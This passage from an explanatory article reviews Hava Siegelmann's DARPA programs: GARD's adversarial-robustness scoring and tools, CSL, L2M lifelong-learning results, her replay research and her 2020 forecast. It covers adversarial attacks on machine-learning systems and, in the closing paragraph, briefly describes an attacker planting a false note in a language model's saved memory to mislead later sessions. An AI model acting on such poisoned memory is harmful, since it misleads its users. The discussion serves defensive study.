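Defenses usually reduce accuracy slightly, so it is reasonable to assume that M does not exceed N. Under that assumption, DFOM is at most 1 and DIBD is at most 1/r. DIBD can therefore exceed 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and here it recovers 37.5 percent.

For sound and video, a DIBD above 100 requires a baseline that recovers less than 1 percent of the accuracy lost to the attack. With the same N and P, the baseline would have to raise accuracy from 10 percent to less than 10.8. A baseline this weak was plausible in 2019, when, according to the call, the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems and no defenses against them. But when B is so close to P, small changes in B change the score greatly. A perfect defense would score 160 against a baseline of 10.5 percent and 80 against a baseline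 of 11. If anyone developed a moderately useful baseline, even a perfect defense could not reach the goal.

DFOM is the more informative of the two scores, but neither includes the defended system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, which is most of the time for most systems. In the call, DARPA also asked evaluators to consider errors in detecting attacks, computing time and energy use, and warned that a defense could meet its goal and still be too resource-intensive to use.

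The pass mark is also ambiguous. Scores vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results for a given attack. Read literally, this means only the best tenth of samples need to reach the target. DARPA may have meant that nine samples in ten should reach it, which is far harder.

### What followed under Bruce Draper

Shortly before work began, Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the program Siegelmann had designed. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative, Draper recalled that another program manager had just started the project and "had to leave DARPA unexpectedly". DARPA's call for proposals lists Siegelmann as the technical contact, so the aims, structure and scores date from her term and the results from Draper's. DARPA had asked bidders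 to assume a start on 1 December 2019. In April 2020 Intel announced that it and Georgia Tech would lead one of the teams, and about two years into the program Draper told Federal News Network that 13 teams were at work.

The program's clearest product is a set of free tools, which DARPA (2021) announced that December. The main one is Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can test a defense against known attacks, change the scenario and test again. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that originated outside GARD and that the program expanded. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers test whether object detectors can withstand physical patches like the sticker on the stop sign.

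Google Research contributed a collection of defenses it knew to be broken, so that others could practice finding the faults. This addresses the problem Siegelmann started from. DARPA reported that researchers still often believed a defense would work against a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

In her call, Siegelmann had requested a testbed that other organizations could use and a library of published attacks, and Armory closely matches that request. Draper put more emphasis on the community around the tools, comparing it to the one in cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them.

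Draper also had a more modest idea of success than Siegelmann, who had said in 2019 that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any one defense could be perfect forever, since nobody had ever found one in ordinary computer security. He hoped that developers would use common tools, so that when someone found a better defense, everyone could install it quickly. This aim was more realistic given the arms race described in the call, but it accepted the pattern of attack and repair that GARD was supposed to end.

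A sound theoretical foundation had been the first of the program's three objectives, but about a year before the funding ended, Draper said that theory also lagged behind practice, with "still a long way to go". Cryptographers can estimate how much security a longer key provides, but he said there was no equivalent for attacks on AI.

GARD wound down in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Some of the tools went to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department and could adapt them to military needs. IBM and Two Six Technologies, which developed the toolbox and Armory, planned to continue that work without DARPA funding.

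It is unclear whether any defense met the phase 3 goals. Matt Turek, deputy director of Siegelmann's former office, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses", but gave no figures. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the tools but no DFOM or DIBD scores. "State of the art" means only that a defense outperforms others, and one that recovered half of the lost accuracy might do so while falling far short of 0.95. The missing scores are a serious gap for a program with such exact numerical goals, and without them nobody can credit GARD with finding the general defenses it sought.

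In March 2025, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a successor of sorts. SABER is building a red team, a group of specialists who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team will test autonomous ground and air vehicles that could be in service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions.

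GARD had excluded military systems from the start, so this is not evidence that the program failed. But it does leave Siegelmann's original warning in doubt. In 2019 she spoke of "chaos that could ensue in the near future", but about three years later Draper said that known attacks were few and mostly mischief. When DARPA set up SABER, it said that nobody had yet demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The weakness she identified is real, but it is still unclear how much damage an adversary could do with it outside the laboratory.

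### Cooperative Secure Learning and smaller projects

UMass Amherst also lists Cooperative Secure Learning (CSL) among her programs. Hospitals, companies and agencies could often train better models by pooling their data, but privacy law or trade secrecy prevents them from sharing it. According to DARPA's *CSL*, the aim is to let them improve one another's models while each keeps its data and models private. The possible methods included computing directly on encrypted data, splitting a calculation so that no participant sees another's inputs, and adding noise so that the results reveal little about any one record. DARPA would judge them on accuracy, privacy and whether they ran fast enough to be practical. Under one contract, worth about $1 million, BAE Systems (2021) worked with New York University on a way for security centers to learn from one another's network logs without exposing details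 that would help an attacker. Joint training can conflict with GARD's aims, because a participant can more easily corrupt the shared model when nobody else is allowed to inspect its data. By April 2023 Joshua Baron was leading the project, according to DOT&E's *CSL* (2023), a notice from the Pentagon's testing office. DARPA now lists the project as complete.

According to UMass Amherst, DARPA recognized three smaller projects when it gave Siegelmann a medal in 2020. One was a system that keeps blood glucose at safe levels in critical-care patients and people with diabetes, giving insulin to lower it and dextrose to raise it. Another developed sensors that identify dangerous chemicals from a safe distance. The third worked backward from an attack to determine how it was made, to help secure the system and find the attacker. The university gives no test results for any of them.

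### Her term and her medal

Accounts of how long Siegelmann stayed at DARPA differ. Her DARPA staff page, *Dr. Hava Siegelmann*, confirms that she joined in July 2016, on leave from UMass Amherst. Her university page gives her a four-year term, while the host of her 2020 radio interview said three years. If Draper remembered correctly, she left shortly before GARD's teams started work, in late 2019 or early 2020. Her stay would then have been about three and a half years, and both figures would be the result of rounding.

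The medal was the Meritorious Public Service Medal, which UMass Amherst described as the third-highest honor that the Department of the Army can give a private citizen. The Jerusalem Post's *UMass Amherst AI expert wins major US Army civilian award* ranked it third among the honors of the whole Defense Department. The newspaper's headline is nearly the same as the university's, so the university's version is probably the original and more reliable. The radio host was wrong to call the medal the Defense Department's highest civilian honor. The secretary of defense's highest award to private citizens is the Medal for Distinguished Public Service, according to MIT's *Eric Evans receives Department of Defense Medal for Distinguished Public Service* (2024).

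According to the citation, Siegelmann received the medal for creating and managing some of DARPA's largest AI programs, and the record supports this. The medal is not much evidence of whether GARD worked, because the program's teams had barely begun when she received it.

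## Measured results, her research at UMass Amherst and her forecast, 2020 to 2026

Unlike GARD, L2M produced a published set of scores. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program judged the five systems its teams had built. Each system learned in a simulator. Four controlled, respectively, a household robot, a drone, a road vehicle and an agent exploring open terrain, and the fifth played parts of the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluators and the research teams chose the measures together, whereas GARD separated the people who set the tests from the teams being tested.

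Each system went through many "lifetimes", usually with the same few tasks in a different order each time. The evaluators tested it on the tasks between periods of learning. For some measures they also needed a single-task expert, a comparison system trained on only one of the tasks.

### The five measures

- Performance maintenance (PM) is the difference between a system's later scores on a task and its score when it first learned the task. The threshold is 0, and a negative value means forgetting.
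- Forward transfer (FT) is the system's score on a task it has not yet learned, after learning a different one, divided by its score before. The threshold is 1.
- Backward transfer (BT) is the same ratio for a task the system already knows. If learning task B lowers its score on task A from 50 to 40, BT is 0.8. The threshold is again 1.
- Relative performance (RP) compares the system with a single-task expert that has had a similar amount of experience. Above 1, the lifelong learner is better.
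- Sample efficiency (SE) compares how quickly the two improve and the level they reach. Above 1, the lifelong learner is again ahead.

The averages for the latest version of each system were:

| Team and simulated task | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, finding objects in a home | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne, recognizing objects from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
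| HRL, driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne, exploring | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI, StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

All five systems passed the threshold for forward transfer, and none fell below it for backward transfer. Four did better than the single-task experts on both of the last two measures. The systems did worst on memory, where only two had a positive PM, and Pennsylvania's varied so much between runs that it could have been due to chance.

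Teledyne's was the only system to meet all five thresholds, but its test was probably among the easier ones. The system had to recognize two groups of objects, emergency vehicles and traffic-control equipment, at different times of day, and each group had only two or three kinds of object. It also relied on a vision network that others had trained, and it needed each task to have a clearly different context.

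Baker and colleagues also report earlier versions and experiments with altered components, for a total of 18 configurations and 90 scores. They count 52 scores that met the threshold in the text, but 45 out of 85 in a table caption. Neither total is easy to reproduce. Some of the significance tests also seem to run in the wrong direction, since they give strong evidence that scores far below the threshold exceed it. Counting only averages above the threshold with a p-value under 0.05 gives 3 for PM, 13 for FT, 9 for BT, 10 for RP and 14 for SE, or 49 of 90.

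The high forward-transfer (FT) scores may be misleading because FT is a ratio, so a system that starts near zero on a new task can score 10 after a small gain. Baker and colleagues found that some starting scores were close to zero. They devised a second formula for such cases but reported the ratios because ratios are easier to interpret.

### Fast learning against lasting memory

The Pennsylvania team's classification test shows the central difficulty most clearly. A simulated robot wandered through homes collecting images, and the system learned to recognize one family of objects after another, such as chairs, sofas and cushions. The team compared a factorized network, meant to limit forgetting, with a design that used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly.

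The meta-learning system learned faster, with a sample efficiency of 3.40 against 1.61, but it also forgot far more, with a performance maintenance of −20.81 against −0.44. A car built on it might learn to handle icy roads sooner but forget some of what it knew about dry ones. The team chose to develop the other design, which learned more slowly but forgot less.

The same team's object-finding robot had this problem too. Its first version had a PM of −60.1, which a factorized design raised to −14.0. Further tuning raised PM to 4.4 but reduced sample efficiency from 1.88 to 0.83, so the robot learned less efficiently than a single-task expert.

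Stronger protection for old skills does not always improve memory, however. HRL's driving system guarded the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When the tasks came in short, alternating blocks, the team cut this protection to a tenth of its strength, and PM rose from −2.73 to 0.26, but sample efficiency fell by about half. HRL had predicted the improvement in PM, reasoning that strong protection would preserve skills the system had only half learned. Timing also mattered in SRI's StarCraft system, which had a "sleep" phase for consolidating what it had learned. PM rose from −5.68 to −0.53 when this phase began after the system detected a change in its surroundings, instead of on a fixed schedule. Siegelmann had called this problem selective plasticity, and the teams made progress on it but did not solve it.

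### What the scores leave out

The thresholds require perfect memory and no interference between tasks, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge can penalize a system too heavily. HRL's −0.24, for instance, is a very small loss. But the lifetimes were short, and HRL's consisted of only three driving tasks with two variants each.

The evaluators also tried to measure whether a system recovers faster from disruptions as it gains experience. This was closest to Siegelmann's graph of a machine that recovers after a surprise. They dropped the measure, partly because some systems never got back to their earlier performance and partly because the scores were too noisy to show when a system had recovered. They also chose not to measure how much computing the systems used.

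None of the five measures concerns safety, although safety and monitoring was one of the capabilities Siegelmann had asked for. Crashes affected the scores of HRL's vehicle indirectly, because a collision lost it points and ended the drive. But the scores do not show how often the vehicle crashed while learning, or whether it stayed within limits that its makers had set. They therefore do not test her prediction that L2M technologies would make self-driving cars safer than human drivers.

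### Why a network needs to rehearse

As a researcher, Siegelmann also worked on forgetting. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) proposed a remedy modeled on the brain. Gido van de Ven ran the experiments and wrote the first draft, and Siegelmann contributed to the concept and the editing.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. If someone always tells it which pair an image belongs to, it only has to keep two separate skills, and methods that protect important weights work well. But if it has to choose among all four animals, it must also tell cats from cows, which it has never seen together. While it trains on the second pair, "cat" is never the right answer, so it can reduce its errors by no longer answering "cat".

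The effect is drastic even with handwritten digits, an easy problem for a modern network. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021), a follow-up without Siegelmann, reports results for a network that learns the ten digits two at a time. With no protection, the network ended at 19.9 percent accuracy, about what it would get by recognizing only the last two digits. Two standard methods of protecting important weights did no better. Training on all ten digits together gave 98.2 percent.

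Replay solves the problem by bringing the old classes back. The simplest way is to store old examples, but privacy rules may forbid this, and the store keeps growing. Generative replay uses a second network, a generator, to produce imitations instead:

1. The classifier and the generator both train on the first task.
2. Before the next task, the generator produces imitations of the old examples, and the classifier labels them.
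3. Both networks train on a mixture of new examples and imitations, and the cycle repeats.

After N tasks, counting the current one, the classifier minimizes

L = (1/N) L_new + (1 − 1/N) L_replay

where the two terms are its errors on the new examples and on the imitations. By the tenth task, replay has 90 percent of the weight. This does not mean retraining on everything, because the number of imitations in each training step stays fixed. With the digits, generative replay reached 91.3 percent, and even one imitation for every 128 new examples was enough to beat the methods without replay. The likely reason is that keeping a skill is much easier than learning it. When the researchers reset the network before each task, so that it had to relearn everything, a few imitations were no longer enough.

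### Why ordinary replay breaks down

The researchers then tried 100 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of the digit images in a different fixed way. Ordinary generative replay did well for the first ten, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about 15. They concluded that the generator's imitations had become too poor. The generator learns the oldest tasks only from its own earlier output, so its errors can build up.

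Problems appeared sooner with natural images. The network was tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 classes, and learned ten classes at a time. The generator could not produce usable photographs, and ordinary replay was barely better than no protection.

Van de Ven and colleagues made five changes. They merged the generator into the classifier, let it produce examples of a chosen class, and had it use a different subset of its units for each class or task. They also labeled each imitation with a probability for every class instead of a single class. The fifth change, internal replay, mattered most for the photographs.

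In internal replay, the generator produces features instead of pictures. The network's first five layers convert the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image into 1,024 features. The generator imitates these features, and its output enters the network after the fifth layer. Features are easier to imitate than pictures because the early layers have already removed much of the image's complexity. The idea came from the brain, since people can picture a face without any signal reaching the retina.

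Internal replay works only if the early layers stay the same, because otherwise the replayed features would no longer match their output. The researchers therefore trained these layers in advance on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, and then froze them. They acknowledge that this probably limits what the network can learn from very different images. The method reduces forgetting partly by stopping these layers from learning, which is an awkward compromise for research aimed at machines that keep adapting. The 100 digit tasks did not use internal replay, so the other changes account for the improvement there.

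The 2021 paper allows a direct comparison on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 8.0% |
| Ordinary generative replay | 9.2% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 21.5% |
| Brain-inspired replay with synaptic intelligence | 34.4% |
| A simple linear classifier on fixed features | 44.5% |
| A separate generative model for each class | 49.6% |
| Joint training on all classes | 54.1% |

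Synaptic intelligence, one of the methods that protect important weights, fails on this problem when used alone but helps a great deal when combined with replay. Together they recovered about 57 percent of the accuracy lost to forgetting, but remained almost 20 points below joint training. Part of that gap may come from the jointly trained network's freedom to adjust its early layers rather than from forgetting.

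UMass Amherst's *The Brain’s Memory Abilities Inspire AI Experts* announced that the team had "successfully addressed" a major obstacle. The paper more cautiously calls forgetting in this setting "still an unsolved problem". It also suggested that replay might be unavoidable, but the best method in the 2021 comparison does not need it. That method trains a separate model of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose model best accounts for it. Learning about cows therefore leaves the model of cats unchanged, but the system must run every model each time it classifies an image.

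L2M and IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, helped fund both papers. Siegelmann therefore co-authored work partly funded by L2M, the program she had created. The 2020 paper declares no competing interests, and its code is public, so others can check the results.

*Teaching AI to Remember* (Kim, 2025) later compared versions of the method with and without internal replay on CIFAR-100, measuring accuracy on each group of classes just after training on it and again at the end. Internal replay reduced forgetting, but the network also learned each new group less well initially. The version with synaptic intelligence retained the most but had the lowest initial accuracy, and every other version still forgot drastically. The L2M teams found the same tradeoff between learning and retention in their simulators.

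Kim also reports that internal replay makes the network's representations of different classes overlap more. The evidence for this is weaker, because the classes overlapped heavily in every version, even those without internal replay.

### Her other research since 2020

Siegelmann returned to UMass Amherst, where she directs the Biologically Inspired Neural and Dynamical Systems Laboratory. UMass Amherst lists among her publications a 2022 review of the biology behind lifelong learning, written jointly by L2M researchers.

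Her theoretical work also moved closer to machines that people could build. In 2021 Stephen Chung and Siegelmann proved that a network whose units have fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, provided it can add units when it needs more memory. The network therefore doesn't need to store unlimited memory in the digits of a few numbers, which made her early networks vulnerable to noise. It can compute exactly what an ordinary computer can.

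More recently she has turned to groups of learners. UMass Amherst's *Publications* lists "Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning", which she published with Prithviraj Tarale and Edward Rietman in January 2025. In a group, one car's experience of ice could help the others, though a mistake could spread in the same way. Her laboratory had two papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. UMass Amherst reports that she spoke to European politicians in Vienna about the need to regulate AI. She is an adjunct professor and senior research adviser at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, according to her profile on bepress, a site that hosts academics' pages.

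### The five-year forecast

In June 2020 Siegelmann said that some L2M improvements were already going into real-world systems, but she named no products. UMass Amherst paraphrased her as predicting that within five years, AI systems would mainly be L2M systems or include L2M components. That five-year period ended in mid-2025.

If "the L2M variety" is read strictly, as machines that "will improve their performance over their lifetimes", the program's stated goal (DARPA, 2018), the forecast was wrong. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models, whose weights generally stay the same between releases. A conversation does not change them. Developers gather new data, train a new version, test it and release it, which is much the cycle that Siegelmann wanted to replace. Some narrower systems, such as video recommenders, update themselves continually, but they did so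 before L2M.

Language models can adapt through their context, the text they process before answering. A user can put instructions, documents or worked examples there, and the model can often pick up a new task from them. Many products also save notes from earlier sessions and put the relevant ones back into the context later. In the notation used earlier for a learning machine, the weights w stay fixed and the experience enters through the input x. Siegelmann's early theorems showed that a network with fixed weights can learn in principle. Language models do a limited form of this in practice, but they don't store memories in the digits of a few numbers.

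If "incorporate L2M components" is read loosely enough to include any form of memory or replay, the forecast came true, as it was almost bound to, since developers commonly mix older data into later training to limit forgetting. But replay is much older than L2M (van de Ven and colleagues cite work on it from 1995), so its use in a product doesn't show that the program had any influence. To credit L2M, one would have to trace a component in a widely used system back to one of the program's teams, and the results that Baker and colleagues report all come from simulators.

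Her diagnosis has held up better than her forecast. Most leading models are still frozen after training, and training them further on something new can still damage older skills. Context and notes only partly make up for this. A note can record that a user prefers metric units, but it cannot easily replace a skill that takes thousands of attempts to learn. A correction from one user also doesn't help other users until the developer retrains the model or shares the correction some other way.

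She was less right about the consequences. She had said that retraining does not scale, but developers now retrain very large models repeatedly, keeping the old version in service until the new one is ready. A carmaker can also collect data from a whole fleet, retrain centrally and send the same tested update to every car. With this approach, performance rises in steps instead of continuously. Broad training has also made frozen models far better at tasks their makers never specifically prepared them for, which weakens her argument that a machine must change its weights to cope with the unexpected.

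The safety problem she raised still exists when a model's weights are frozen. A model with saved notes can behave differently from the version its developer tested, even though its weights are the same. An attacker who plants a false note can mislead the model in later sessions, much as a corrupted training example can mislead a system that keeps learning during use.
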